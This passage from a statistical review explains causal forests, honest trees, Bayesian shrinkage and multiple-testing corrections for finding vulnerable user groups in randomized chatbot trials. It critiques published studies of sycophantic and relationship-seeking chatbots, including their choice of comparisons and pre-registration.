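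The score measures how much of the variation in effects a split explains. Using the true effects, a split on severe loneliness scores 0.05 × 0.95 × (10 − 2)² = 3.04, which is all the variation in effects in this trial.

An irrelevant characteristic can also score well by chance. With a standard deviation of 20, it scores 4 × 20² / 2,000 = 0.8 on average, however it divides the users. If the survey also recorded 20 irrelevant yes/no characteristics, independent of one another, the chance that at least one scores above 3.04 is about 65%. If the tree splits on one that does, and half the users have that characteristic, the estimated effects in the two halves differ by at least about 3.5 points. A tree that uses the same data to choose the split and estimate the effects will report this gap, even though warmth affects both groups equally.

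Honesty removes this bias. An honest tree uses each user's score either to choose the splits or to estimate the effects in the leaves, but not both. Wager and Athey's version randomly divides the tree's users into halves, one for each task. Chance can still produce a useless split in the first half, but it doesn't affect the scores in the second half, so the estimated gap is zero on average.

An honest tree is more likely to miss the lonely users because it has only 1,000 users with which to choose splits. With that sample, an irrelevant characteristic scores 1.6 on average, and the chance that at least one of the 20 scores above 3.04 rises from 65% to about 97%. But the tree's estimates for the groups it does form are unbiased.

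### From trees to a weighted comparison

A single tree can change completely if a few users drop out of the data. A forest therefore grows each tree on a different random subsample, drawn without replacement, and usually chooses each split from a random selection of the characteristics. It also redraws the two honest halves for every tree, so each user's data are used to choose splits in some trees and to estimate effects in others. In the invented trial, a subsample of half the users leaves 500 for choosing splits and 500 for estimating effects. Only about 25 of the 500 users for estimating effects are vulnerable, 12 or 13 in each arm.

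Wager and Athey average the trees' estimates. Athey, Tibshirani and Wager (2016), in *Generalized Random Forests*, use the trees differently, to decide which users to compare. For a user with characteristics x, every other user i gets a weight

wᵢ(x) = average over all trees of [1 / (size of x's leaf) if i is in that leaf, and 0 if not].

Suppose a forest has two trees, and the leaves containing x hold 10 and 40 users. A user in both leaves gets a weight of (1/10 + 1/40)/2 = 0.0625, and a user in only the larger one gets 0.0125. The weights of all users add up to 1. The forest then makes a single weighted comparison between users of the warm and plain chatbots, giving the most weight to those most like x on the characteristics that separate effects.

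Before growing the trees, researchers normally residualize the data, which *Variable importance for causal forests* (2023) describes as the first step of the algorithm in practice. As in the R-learner, they subtract from each user's score and arm the values predicted without that user's data. With Ỹ = Y − m̂(X) and T̃ = T − ê(X), the estimate is the slope of a weighted regression of Ỹ on T̃:

τ̂(x) = Σ wᵢ(x)(T̃ᵢ − T̄)(Ỹᵢ − Ȳ) / Σ wᵢ(x)(T̃ᵢ − T̄)²,

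where T̄ and Ȳ are the weighted means of T̃ and Ỹ. The R-learner fits one function to all users, whereas the forest solves this regression afresh around each x.

This matters even in a randomized trial. Take the scores from the rollout, with a plain mean of 30 + 0.2v² and an effect of 1 + v, but with users randomized equally to the two arms. Suppose that, by chance, the warm users in a small leaf all have a vulnerability score of 9 and the plain users all have 7. The warm users average 56.2 and the plain users 39.8, a raw difference of 16.4 points, although the true effects are 10 and 8. The mean score across both arms is 51.2 at v = 9 and 43.8 at v = 7. Subtracting these means leaves averages of 5 for the warm users and −4 for the plain users, a difference of 9.

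In simulations with 800 people, 10 characteristics and treatment that depended on those characteristics, residualizing cut the mean squared error by more than half. It made almost no difference in a randomized design where the characteristics did not predict the average score, because there was nothing to remove. Residualizing should help more in a chatbot trial where lonely people rely more on any assistant.

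Athey and colleagues also made the search faster by not recomputing the effects for every possible cut. Their algorithm gives each user a number that measures how far that user pulls the group's estimated effect up or down. When the arms are the same size, this number is twice the difference between the user's outcome and their arm's mean, with the sign reversed for plain users. A warm user 10 points above the warm mean gets +20, and a plain user 10 points above the plain mean gets −20. An ordinary regression tree can then choose the cut, using these numbers as the outcomes.

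### What the theorems guarantee

Wager and Athey proved that the estimate at a given x is consistent, meaning it converges to the true effect as the trial grows. They also proved that its error, divided by its standard deviation, approaches a normal distribution centered on zero. A researcher can estimate that standard deviation from how the trees' estimates vary with which users are in their subsamples. An interval of 1.96 of these estimated standard deviations either side of the estimate then covers the true effect with a probability that approaches 95% as the trial grows.

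Athey and colleagues extended both results to the weighted version but estimated the standard error differently. They grow the trees in small batches, each from a random half of the data, and compare the variation between batches with the variation within them. Their proof covers residuals from cross-fitting, but they recommend leave-one-out predictions, which are quicker.

The proofs need several conditions. Mean scores in each arm must change gradually with the characteristics, and every kind of user must have a chance of being in either arm. The trees must be honest, and each characteristic must have some chance of being chosen for a split. Each side of a split must also keep at least a fixed share α of the users in the group. Wager and Athey call this α-regularity and require α to be no greater than 0.2. It makes leaves shrink steadily along every characteristic as the trial grows, which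 limits the bias.

The subsamples must grow quickly as well, in proportion to n^β, with β above

1 − [1 + (d/π) × log(1/α) / log(1/(1 − α))]⁻¹.

Here d is the number of characteristics and π/d is the minimum chance that each one is chosen for a split. With ten characteristics, β must exceed 0.986 even at the most favorable values (α = 0.2 and π = 1). If we ignore logarithmic factors, the standard error then falls by less than 5% when the trial grows a thousandfold. This bound is very pessimistic, and Wager and Athey think it could be improved when only a few characteristics matter. Still, researchers with a trial of 2,000 users can't rely on the theorem alone.

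Simulations give a better idea of what happens at realistic sample sizes. Wager and Athey simulated 500 people with a true effect of zero and treatment probabilities that varied from person to person. The 95% intervals contained the true effect 95% of the time when each person had 2 characteristics, but 85% of the time when each had 30.

They also found that forests flatten the peaks of the true effect, especially near the edges of the data. This is a problem when looking for vulnerable users, who tend to be at the edge. A user at v = 10 has only less vulnerable neighbors, so the forest is likely to underestimate the effect on that user.

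### Tiny leaves

Balanced splits turn out to be more than a technical convenience. Cattaneo, Klusowski and Yu (2026), in *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects*, studied single trees that choose their splits greedily without any balance condition. They made everything else easy, with random assignment, well-behaved noise and an effect that is the same for everyone. For an honest tree and any b between 0 and 1, they proved that in large trials

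P( largest error at any x ≥ C n^(−b/2) ) ≥ C′b,

where C and C′ are positive constants that do not depend on n. Since b can be as small as one likes, the worst error can shrink more slowly than any power of n. Take b = 0.1. When a trial grows from 1,000 users to a million, this floor under the worst error falls by only 29%, whereas the error of a simple difference in means falls by 97%. The probability C′b is small when b is small, but it does not fade as the trial grows.

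Honesty lowers the floor only by a factor of √(log log n), which is about 1.6 for a million users. It doesn't fix the underlying problem, which is that the tree still chooses its splits greedily.

Suppose warmth adds 2 points for everyone, so that any difference between the two sides of a split is due to chance. The average score of a split is 0.8 wherever the cut falls, but the algorithm picks the highest score, which often lies near an edge. Moving a cut from the 1,000th user to the 1,004th barely changes the two groups, so neighboring cuts in the middle have almost identical scores. Moving it from the 4th user to the 8th doubles the smaller group, so the score can change much more. Scores near the edges therefore vary more independently of each other, which makes an extreme score more likely there. Cattaneo and colleagues show that, in large trials with n users, the first split leaves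 at most n^b users on one side with probability at least b/e, where e is about 2.718. For b = 1/2, the probability is at least 18% that the smaller side has at most √n users, or 100 out of 10,000. Later splits may divide those users further.

In the invented trial, the effect estimate from a leaf with two users of the warm chatbot and two of the plain one has a standard error of 20 points. An estimate of +20 or −20 would not be unusual, even though the true effect is 2.

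Average error can be low even when small leaves have large errors, because those errors apply to few users. For a fixed set of leaves, each one adds about 0.8 to the mean squared error, whatever its size. A tree with a four-user leaf and a 1,996-user leaf therefore has a typical error of about 1.3 points, the same as a tree with two equal leaves. In the same constant-effect setting, Cattaneo and colleagues prove that the average squared error of an honest tree of depth K is at most a constant times 2^K log⁵(n)/n, which shrinks quickly as n grows if the depth is fixed. But when a developer sorts users by estimated effect, the tiny leaves will be at the top and bottom of the list.

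Their simulations match this account. With 1,000 people, two evenly distributed characteristics and no effect, the error over 2,000 repetitions was smallest in the middle of the data and rose towards the edges. It also rose with each extra level of the tree, from one to five. They then used data from a randomized trial of job training in 16 areas of the United States. Within each arm, they shuffled people's characteristics, which broke any link with the outcome and so made the true effect the same for everyone. Errors were again largest where there were few people, for all three splitting rules they tried and with or without honesty. The same problem therefore occurs with the uneven distributions of real survey data, but this test doesn't show how often it leads to bad estimates when effects vary.

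These results are consistent with the theorems about forests, which assume balanced splits and so exclude tiny leaves. The slow rate applies to single trees, and Cattaneo and colleagues leave open what happens to forests of unbalanced trees. Averaging should help, because different subsamples produce different tiny leaves. But users at the edge of the data could fall in a tiny leaf in any tree, so their estimates probably remain the least reliable.

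Researchers often set a minimum leaf size instead of a minimum share. One package for causal trees defaults to two treated and two untreated people per leaf, which would allow the 20-point standard error. Requiring 20 in each arm reduces it to 6.3 points. A fixed minimum limits the standard error in a trial of a given size, but it does not satisfy the balance condition, which requires the smaller side of a split to grow with the group. Anyone citing the theorems has to check that the software enforces a minimum share at every split.

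The balance requirement makes it harder to isolate the small groups of users this kind of analysis is meant to protect. If α is 0.2, the first split cannot separate out the 5% of users who are severely lonely. If loneliness is measured as a continuous score, the tree needs at least two splits to isolate them. If it is recorded as yes or no, the tree cannot split on it until splits on other characteristics have produced a group in which at least 20% are lonely. A smaller α permits the split but weakens the guarantee.

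### When honesty helps

Many packages grow honest forests by default. Hou and Fernández-Loría (2025), in *Honesty in Causal Forests*, tested whether that default gives the most accurate conditional effects. They used 7,500 datasets from a 2016 competition. The datasets combine 58 real characteristics of infants in a health program with simulated outcomes, so the true effects are known. They reassigned treatment by a coin flip, trained on 4,000 people and tested on 802. For each dataset, they tuned the minimum leaf size separately for the honest and non-honest forests. They then set aside 496 datasets in which neither forest passed a test for real differences in effects.

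The forest without honesty was more accurate on about 75% of the remaining 7,004 datasets. Honest forests needed up to 27% more data to match it. But in the tenth of datasets with the weakest signal, honest forests did equally well with about 7% less data.

An honest forest searches less effectively for differences in effects, so it misses more of the real variation and its estimates are more biased, but they vary less from sample to sample. Hou and Fernández-Loría therefore treat honesty as a form of regularization, a restriction that makes a model more stable and less flexible. Flexibility helps more when effects differ a great deal and the trial is large, while stability helps more when the differences are faint.

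Chatbot trials are probably closer to the weak-signal end. Hou and Fernández-Loría measure the signal as the variance of the conditional effects divided by the variance of the noise. In the invented trial this ratio is 3.04/400, or less than 0.01, despite an interaction of 8 points, because so few users are vulnerable. So the 27% figure is a poor reason to switch honesty off in a typical chatbot trial. Hou and Fernández-Loría suggest that when the signal is this weak, the more important question may be whether to use a causal forest at all.

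For larger trials, they propose choosing between the two forests by their error on held-out users. Their rule starts with the honest forest and switches only if the other one's error is lower by at least one standard error. This picked the worse forest slightly more often than never using honesty did, but its mistakes were smaller. On average, the forest it picked captured 1.2 percentage points less of the true variation in effects than the better of the two, compared with 1.4 points less for never using honesty and 3.4 points less for always using it.

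The proofs behind the confidence intervals require honest trees. A researcher can grow an honest forest for the intervals and a second forest without honesty for the predictions.

### Bayesian causal forests when effects are small

If effects barely differ between users, the best estimates are close to the average effect for everyone. A causal forest shrinks its estimates towards that average only indirectly, through averaging and large leaves. A Bayesian causal forest does so explicitly. It fits one sum of small trees to the baseline scores and another to the effects, each with its own prior. A prior is a probability distribution that describes which values are plausible before seeing the data. One that favors similar effects shrinks the estimated differences between users towards zero, most strongly where there is little data.

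Such a prior protects against false discoveries, but it can also hide a large effect in a small group. For a simpler calculation, suppose differences between groups have a prior centered on zero with a standard deviation of 2 points. The chance difference of 3.5 points between two halves of the invented trial has a standard error of 1.8, and the prior shrinks it to 1.9. The estimate of the real 8-point difference between vulnerable users and everyone else has a standard error of 4.1, because each arm has only 50 vulnerable users. If that estimate happened to be exactly 8 points, the prior would shrink it to 1.5.

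Alam, Kundu and Linero (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Subgroup Detection With Bayesian Machine Learning*, studied how shrinkage affects uncertainty when the same data are used to find groups and to estimate the effects in them. Reusing the data this way normally exaggerates the differences between groups. The intervals contained the true group effects far too rarely with flat priors, which do not shrink the estimates, but could reach the intended coverage with suitable shrinkage priors. This approach is an attractive alternative to honesty because every user contributes to both steps. But the evidence comes from simulations, and the approach depends on a well-chosen prior, whereas an honest estimate for a given group is unbiased whatever the true effects are.

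Alam and colleagues also warn that estimated differences in effects are very sensitive to the amount of shrinkage. Several reasonable methods found very different amounts of variation in effects on the same dataset. They recommend estimating effects for a few broad groups instead of for individuals. A researcher who uses a Bayesian causal forest for a chatbot trial should therefore fit it with more than one prior and check whether the same vulnerable group appears each time.

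### Forest, meta-learner or plain regression

A causal forest suits a trial with many thousands of users, plenty of them in each arm, and a long list of characteristics that the researcher has no strong reason to choose between. It can find combinations that nobody thought to specify, such as an effect confined to lonely users who are also new to chatbots. It is also the natural choice for a confidence interval for the effect on a particular kind of user, provided that the trees are honest and balanced and the user is not at the edge of the data.

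A meta-learner is the better choice when the problem has a structure that a forest would not use. In the rollout, for instance, each leaf of a forest would contain very few warm users, while an X-, R- or DR-learner could use the straight-line effect.

Neither method produces groups that are easy to describe. A single causal tree does, but it is unstable. In *Distilling heterogeneous treatment effects*, Huang, Tang and Kenney (2026) propose estimating the effects with any flexible method, fitting a small ordinary tree to those estimates, and using held-out data to measure the effect in each resulting group. The first step smooths out much of the noise that makes causal trees unstable. Their proof that the method finds the right groups assumes that there is a single best way to divide people, which rules out the constant effect studied by Cattaneo and colleagues. If warmth affects everyone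 equally, the small tree will still divide users into groups, and only the held-out estimates can show that the effect is the same in all of them.

For most chatbot trials, with one or two thousand users and a few characteristics chosen in advance, a plain regression is hard to beat:

Y = c₀ + c₁T + c₂X + c₃TX + noise.

The coefficient c₃ is how much the effect of warmth changes when X rises by one unit. If X is a yes/no answer about severe loneliness, c₃ is the interaction. If X is the vulnerability score and the effect is 1 + v, a trial with 1,000 users in each arm estimates the effect at v = 9 with a standard error of about 1.5 points, because the regression fits the line to all the users. An estimate from a leaf covering scores from 8.5 to 9.5 would have a standard error of 2.8. The regression is misleading if the effect doesn't change with X in a straight line, for instance if warmth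 harms only users above v = 8, and it can't find a moderator that the researcher left out. But it doesn't rely on tiny leaves, its intervals are well understood, and a researcher can write down the whole analysis before seeing any data.

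## Chatbot trials that compare a few user groups

Few chatbot trials have estimated c₃ in that regression, the interaction between a personality trait and a user characteristic. Researchers have mostly aimed to measure average effects and compared groups of users only as a secondary question. So far they have found little sign of a vulnerable group, but many of their comparisons were poorly suited to finding one.

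### Relationship-seeking over a month

Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each of their 2,028 British adults to one of five strengths of the steering vector, from −1 (the coldest and most formal) through 0 (no steering) to +1 (the most relationship-seeking). About 400 people talked to each version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomized the topic (personal and emotional matters or British policy debates) and whether the model had memory of earlier conversations. Their main pre-registered comparison was between the two positive strengths and the two negative ones.

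Relationship-seeking raised all four measures of attachment, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Feeling understood rose by 10.3 points, sadness that the week's conversations were over by 6.0, reliance by 2.7 and comfort with sharing personal thoughts by 2.5. People also became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by 5.8 points. Wellbeing hardly changed, with average effects of 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 on social health (−0.02 to 0.10).

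Those narrow intervals rule out a large average harm, but not a large harm to a small group. If relationship-seeking lowered the emotional health of one user in twenty by half a standard deviation and had no effect on anyone else, the average would fall by 0.025 standard deviations, which is well inside the interval.

The trial did collect the data needed to look for such a group. Before the first conversation, participants answered 20 questions about what they wanted from an AI assistant and how they felt about humanlike AI. A clustering algorithm, which groups people with similar answers, divided them into Sceptics (44%) and Enthusiasts (56%). These shares also include the 1,506 people in a parallel trial with a single conversation. Kirk and colleagues added group membership to their regressions as a control. In the notation of the plain regression, that adds c₂X but not c₃TX. It allows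 Enthusiasts to be more attached than Sceptics in every arm, but it assumes that relationship-seeking affects both groups equally. The control was meant to check whether the average effects held, and they did, but it can't show whether the effects differ between the groups.

Even c₃ might not reflect a difference between groups here, because attachment peaked at a strength of +0.5 and was lower at +1. Attachment could peak at different strengths in different groups, and a single straight-line interaction would fit that pattern badly.

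### Why the dependency profile is an outcome

Kirk and colleagues divided participants into types based on what happened during the month. For each person, they estimated whether the model became more or less likeable and engaging ("liking") and whether sadness at the end of the week's conversations rose or fell ("wanting"). In 23.0% of participants, liking fell while wanting rose, which they treat as a sign of dependency. The classification uses only the direction of each trend, so a slight change counts as much as a large one.

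They reported how relationship-seeking changed the frequency of this profile as a number needed to harm, a measure from epidemiology. It is the number of people who must receive a treatment for one more of them to have the harmful outcome:

NNH = 1 / (p₁ − p₀),

where p₁ and p₀ are the shares with that outcome in the treated and comparison arms. The answer was 23, a difference of about 4.3 percentage points (one-sided p = 0.025). Together with the odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that about 25% of people with relationship-seeking models fitted the profile, against 21% of people with relationship-avoiding ones.

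This profile is an outcome, like the reliance score. Nobody has it until the trial is over, and the chatbot helps to determine who gets it, so it doesn't identify which users were vulnerable beforehand. The NNH of 23 describes an average effect on this outcome. A developer can't use the profile to choose a personality for a new user.

The profile doesn't identify the people whom relationship-seeking harmed. About 21% of participants fitted it with the relationship-avoiding models, so many of the 25% who fitted it with the relationship-seeking models might have done so either way. At one extreme, relationship-seeking causes 4% of people to fit the profile and prevents nobody from fitting it. At the other, it causes 25% to fit the profile and prevents a different 21% from fitting it. Both possibilities give the same NNH, and the trial can't distinguish them because it shows each person's response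 to only one version.

Comparing effects between users who fit the profile and those who don't would repeat the mistake of sorting users by their loneliness at the end of the month. The profile can still help find vulnerable users if analysts use it as the regression's outcome. They could test, for instance, whether relationship-seeking raises the risk of fitting the profile more among Enthusiasts than among Sceptics.

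The trial's other NNH, 11, compares people who had both a relationship-seeking model and emotional topics with people who had neither. It gives almost no sign that relationship-seeking does more harm in emotional conversations than in political ones. An NNH of 11 is a difference of 9.1 percentage points, and the two separate effects already add up to 8.7. Each is about 4.3 points, the equivalent of the NNH of 23 for emotional conversations compared with political ones. These figures also don't describe the kind of user who seeks out emotional conversations, because the researchers assigned the topics.

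Sycophancy may have caused some or all of the attachment, because the vector that made the model more relationship-seeking also made it more sycophantic. If one group of users had reacted badly, a developer would not know which of the two traits to reduce. Trials that vary only sycophancy are more useful for that decision.

### Sycophancy against disapproval, neutrality or no chatbot

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reported three pre-registered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being a person whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of that person's behavior. In the third, 800 people talked with a sycophantic or a disapproving chatbot about a real conflict from their own lives.

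On seven-point scales, sycophancy made people more convinced they were right, by 2.0 and 1.5 points in the imagined disputes and 1.0 in the real ones. It also made them less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 points respectively. They still trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

The first experiment separated sycophancy from warmth, which the steering vector had mixed. Each of its 804 participants got a reply that was either sycophantic or not, in either a warm, humanlike style or a neutral, machinelike one. The style had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, and it didn't significantly change the effect of sycophancy on either. For a single reply about a dispute, agreement therefore seems to matter much more than warmth, though this may not hold for attachment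 over a month.

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether the effects of sycophancy varied with demographics, personality and attitudes towards AI. In the first experiment, sycophancy made people more convinced that they were right, and this effect was larger among those who viewed AI favorably. The interaction coefficient was 0.30, compared with an average effect of 2.07. No user trait significantly changed the effects on trust or willingness to return. The researchers infer that almost anyone can be susceptible, not only people already known to be vulnerable.

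The large average effects support the first half of that conclusion, but the second half is less secure. The pre-registered regressions concerned sycophancy, reply style and the reply's apparent source, while the tests of user traits were robustness checks. An interaction can also be nonsignificant even when the effect differs considerably between groups, if one of the groups is small.

In these experiments, sycophancy also had larger effects on people who rated the adviser as more objective. This rating doesn't help in choosing a personality, because the chatbot's reply can change it. Participants often described sycophantic chatbots as "objective" or "honest", so grouping people by this rating breaks the balance that randomization created.

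The experiments by Cheng and colleagues had no neutral arm because people tended to read neutral replies as quiet approval, so some of the measured effect may come from disapproval making people doubt themselves. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral chatbot and gave every version the same instructions about tone. In their three-week trial with 1,364 Americans, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one. The researchers had pre-registered this measure as exploratory.

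In a separate pre-registered experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 592 participants named someone they would normally ask for advice and then discussed a problem with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot made participants expect to need more effort to get this person to understand them. The effect was 0.18 standard deviations overall and 0.21 among those who had named a friend or relative rather than a romantic partner. Comparing these groups is valid because participants named the person before the chatbot could influence their choice. But the results are very weak evidence that the effect differs between the groups. If half of the participants had named a partner, the effect in that half would be about 0.15, and the gap of 0.06 between the halves would have a standard error of about 0.16.

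### Frequent users and the choice of comparison

Conlon and Schwardmann tested how a chatbot changes decisions compared with having no chatbot. In each of ten tasks, participants first said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending a stranger a lot of money or a little. For each task, the researchers then randomly assigned them to decide alone, after talking to the standard chatbot, or after talking to the more sycophantic one. The outcome was the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions.

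The standard chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, even though it was sycophantic. 82% of the 249 researchers surveyed had expected such a chatbot to widen the gap. The more sycophantic chatbot left the gap almost unchanged.

These results conflict less with those of Cheng and colleagues than they seem to. The sycophantic chatbot in their live experiment endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do, and Conlon and Schwardmann's standard chatbot was about as sycophantic as the typical commercial model. The two teams therefore studied roughly similar levels of sycophancy, but Cheng and colleagues compared it with disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with no advice. They also measured different outcomes. A chatbot may have useful information about a tax calculation or an investment, but it is given only one side of a quarrel. A typical chatbot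 could leave people surer of themselves than a critical one would, and still make their financial choices more moderate than if they had decided alone.

The choice of comparison matters just as much for differences between users. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the standard chatbot narrowed the gap more among people who used AI at least weekly than among people who used it less often (p = 0.02), so they see no evidence that frequent users are more vulnerable to being pushed towards extremes. That is a fair conclusion about the effect of having a chatbot, but a developer choosing between two personalities needs the effect of extra sycophancy. The table below gives effects on the gap in standard deviations. Its last column gives the effect of extra sycophancy, calculated as the second effect minus the first.

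| Users | Number | Standard chatbot vs none | More sycophantic vs none | More sycophantic vs standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI at least weekly | 1,029 | −0.260 | −0.032 | +0.228 |
| Use AI less often | 481 | −0.096 | −0.034 | +0.062 |
| Use AI for personal advice | 834 | −0.234 | −0.114 | +0.120 |
| Don't use it for personal advice | 676 | −0.175 | +0.068 | +0.243 |

Frequent users now look like the more affected group. Extra sycophancy removes nearly all the moderating effect that the standard chatbot has on them, while the standard chatbot had little moderating effect on infrequent users to begin with. Yet people who use AI for personal advice appear less affected by extra sycophancy than people who don't, which is hard to explain simply by experience or dependence.

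Neither pattern is strong enough to act on. The difference of about 0.17 between frequent and infrequent users in the last column is as large as the one Conlon and Schwardmann tested, and probably about as uncertain. They divided users in five ways, and a standard correction for five tests would raise their p-value of 0.02 above the usual threshold. They describe their task groupings as pre-registered, but not their user groupings.

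The researchers also asked about AI use after the tasks. This timing is less of a problem than in most trials, because every participant went through all three conditions, so grouping them by their answers leaves the same people in each condition. But people who had just found the chatbots persuasive may have described themselves as more frequent users. Asking at sign-up would have ruled this out.

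### Vulnerable users compared within one arm

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, come closest to the question of psychological vulnerability. They randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least 10 minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. The trial therefore compared a whole product with a different activity, rather than one chatbot trait with another. Of the 155 people who finished, 78 had used the chatbot. On average, using the chatbot made no significant difference to loneliness or social health.

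The researchers pre-registered the hypothesis that vulnerable people would report a greater impact on their social lives. They defined vulnerability using five measures taken on the first day: loneliness, social health, self-esteem, neuroticism and the number of current mental health conditions. A clustering algorithm divided the chatbot users into 31 vulnerable people and 47 others. The reported impact did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.40).

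So the groups came from before the treatment and the hypothesis was public. The comparison is still the wrong one, because it takes place entirely within the chatbot arm. Write V for vulnerable users and O for the others, and let M be a group's mean outcome in an arm. Then

M(V, chatbot) − M(O, chatbot) = interaction + [M(V, control) − M(O, control)].

Guingrich and Graziano tested the left-hand side, which equals the interaction only if the two groups would have had the same outcomes without the chatbot. In the invented trial, the interaction is 8 points, but vulnerable users in the warm arm score 2 points lower than the others (50 against 52) because they already score 10 points lower with the plain assistant. An analyst who looked only at the warm arm would conclude that warmth affects vulnerable users slightly less.

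Guingrich and Graziano ran the same test among the word-game players, and it was also nonsignificant. Two nonsignificant differences don't show that the interaction is zero, since one could be positive and the other negative. Testing the interaction requires subtracting one difference from the other. With groups of this size in both arms, the result would have a standard error of about a third of a standard deviation, so the test could easily miss a substantial interaction.

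Another of their findings shows how much the subtraction can matter. People who wanted more social contact on the first day reported a greater impact from the chatbot, with a coefficient of 0.29 (p < 0.01), but the coefficient among the word-game players was 0.19 (p = 0.09). Most of the association may therefore have nothing to do with chatbots, and the remaining 0.10 could easily be due to chance.

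The outcome in the one-arm test was people's own estimate of the chatbot's effect. The survey asked how harmful or helpful the chatbot had been for their social interactions and for their relationships with family and friends, not how those relationships were going. These estimates can't replace a comparison with the word-game players, because people can't observe the month they would have had without the chatbot. The word-game players also rated the impact of their games, and their ratings did not differ significantly from those of the chatbot users.

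The test also measured only how far each answer was from the neutral midpoint, so "very harmful" and "very helpful" both scored 3. If the chatbot had moderately harmed every vulnerable user and moderately helped everyone else, the two groups would have had identical scores.

A better analysis would be simple, because the researchers measured loneliness and social health in both arms. They could cluster all 155 people together, so that "vulnerable" means the same thing in each arm, and then regress loneliness on day 21 on arm, group, the product of arm and group, and loneliness on day 1. The coefficient on the product would estimate the interaction. The estimate would still be imprecise and would still leave out the 28 people who dropped out.

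### What naming groups in advance buys, and what it can miss

A researcher who names one group before seeing the outcomes has one chance of a false alarm instead of one for every characteristic in the survey. In the invented trial, an honest tree uses half of the users to find the severely lonely group, while a researcher who has already named that group can use all 2,000 to estimate the interaction. An ordinary regression gives the confidence interval. A null result is also more informative, because readers know that the researcher didn't pass over a more promising group to report it.

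The Replika trial shows that pre-registering a hypothesis is not enough. "Vulnerable people will be more affected" does not specify the comparison, and the comparison is where that analysis went wrong. A useful pre-registration specifies the measure, the cutoff, the outcome and the two arms, and names c₃ as the quantity to test. If Conlon and Schwardmann had done this for frequent users, they would have had to decide beforehand whether they were asking about chatbots or about sycophancy.

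The wrong cutoff can almost completely hide a larger effect in a small group. Suppose the researcher in the invented trial pre-registers a comparison between the lonelier half of users and the rest. The 5% who are severely lonely all fall in the lonelier half and make up a tenth of it. The effect of warmth in that half is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 points, against 2 points in the other half. The interaction is 0.8 points instead of 8, with a standard error of about 1.8. The researcher would probably report that loneliness makes no difference, although warmth affects severely lonely users five times as strongly as it affects everyone else.

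Researchers can also choose the wrong characteristic to test. Guingrich and Graziano expected lonelier people to see the chatbot as more humanlike, but found no correlation (0.03). The wish for social contact, which sounds similar, correlated at 0.40 with seeing the chatbot as humanlike, but only at 0.07 with seeing the word games that way. They had pre-registered both hypotheses. If they had chosen only loneliness, the most obvious candidate, they would have had no planned test of the wish for social contact.

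## Many traits, users and outcomes: false positives and their correction

A researcher who isn't sure that loneliness is the right moderator can test several others, along with several chatbot traits and outcomes. This makes the researcher less likely to miss a vulnerable group, but more likely to report one that doesn't exist.

### How tests multiply

Psychologists often summarize personality with the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Suppose researchers set each trait high or low in a chatbot and measure all five in its users. That gives 5 × 5 = 25 interactions for each outcome, such as whether an agreeable chatbot affects neurotic users differently from calm ones. Even if none of the 25 is real, each test has a 5% chance of producing a p-value below 0.05. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one such false positive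 is

1 − 0.95²⁵ = 0.72.

The average number of false positives is 25 × 0.05 = 1.25. With four outcomes there are 100 tests and an average of five.

Test results within a trial are usually correlated, because the same people answer every scale and many of the scales measure similar things. Correlation usually lowers the chance of at least one false positive, but the average number stays at 1.25 because the false positives cluster, so more trials have none and a few have many. Several significant results that seem to confirm one another may therefore all come from the same unlucky sample.

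Some of the choices that multiply tests are harder to see. To test a single interaction, between warmth and loneliness, a researcher can cut loneliness at the median or at the top tenth, use any of three attachment scales, measure attachment after two weeks or four, and keep or drop people who rushed through the survey. That makes 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 versions of one test. They overlap heavily, so the chance of at least one false positive at the 0.05 level is less than the 71% for 24 independent tests, but readers who see only the published version can't work out the actual chance. Running only one version also produces too many false positives if the researcher picks the most promising one after looking at the data.

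### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

Suppose a researcher tests whether the effect of warmth varies with five user characteristics and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. Each correction sets a limit that a p-value must not exceed:

| Characteristic | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
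| Neuroticism | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| Age | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| AI use | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| Sex | 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Without a correction, four of the results are significant. Bonferroni's method divides 0.05 by the number of tests and keeps only loneliness. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, and stops at the first failure. It keeps loneliness and neuroticism. The Benjamini–Hochberg method compares the i-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × i/5. It finds the largest p-value that meets its limit, then keeps that result and every result with a smaller p-value, here loneliness, neuroticism and age.

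Bonferroni's and Holm's methods both keep the chance of even one false positive to at most 5%, however the tests are related. Holm's never keeps fewer results than Bonferroni's, so it is usually the better choice. Benjamini–Hochberg instead controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among the results it keeps. This guarantee is weaker and holds only for independent tests and some kinds of positive correlation, but the method misses fewer real effects. A 5% false discovery rate is an average over many possible trials, so the chance that a particular result is false can differ from 5%. A result that barely survives is more likely to be false than one with a much smaller p-value.

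### Which tests belong together

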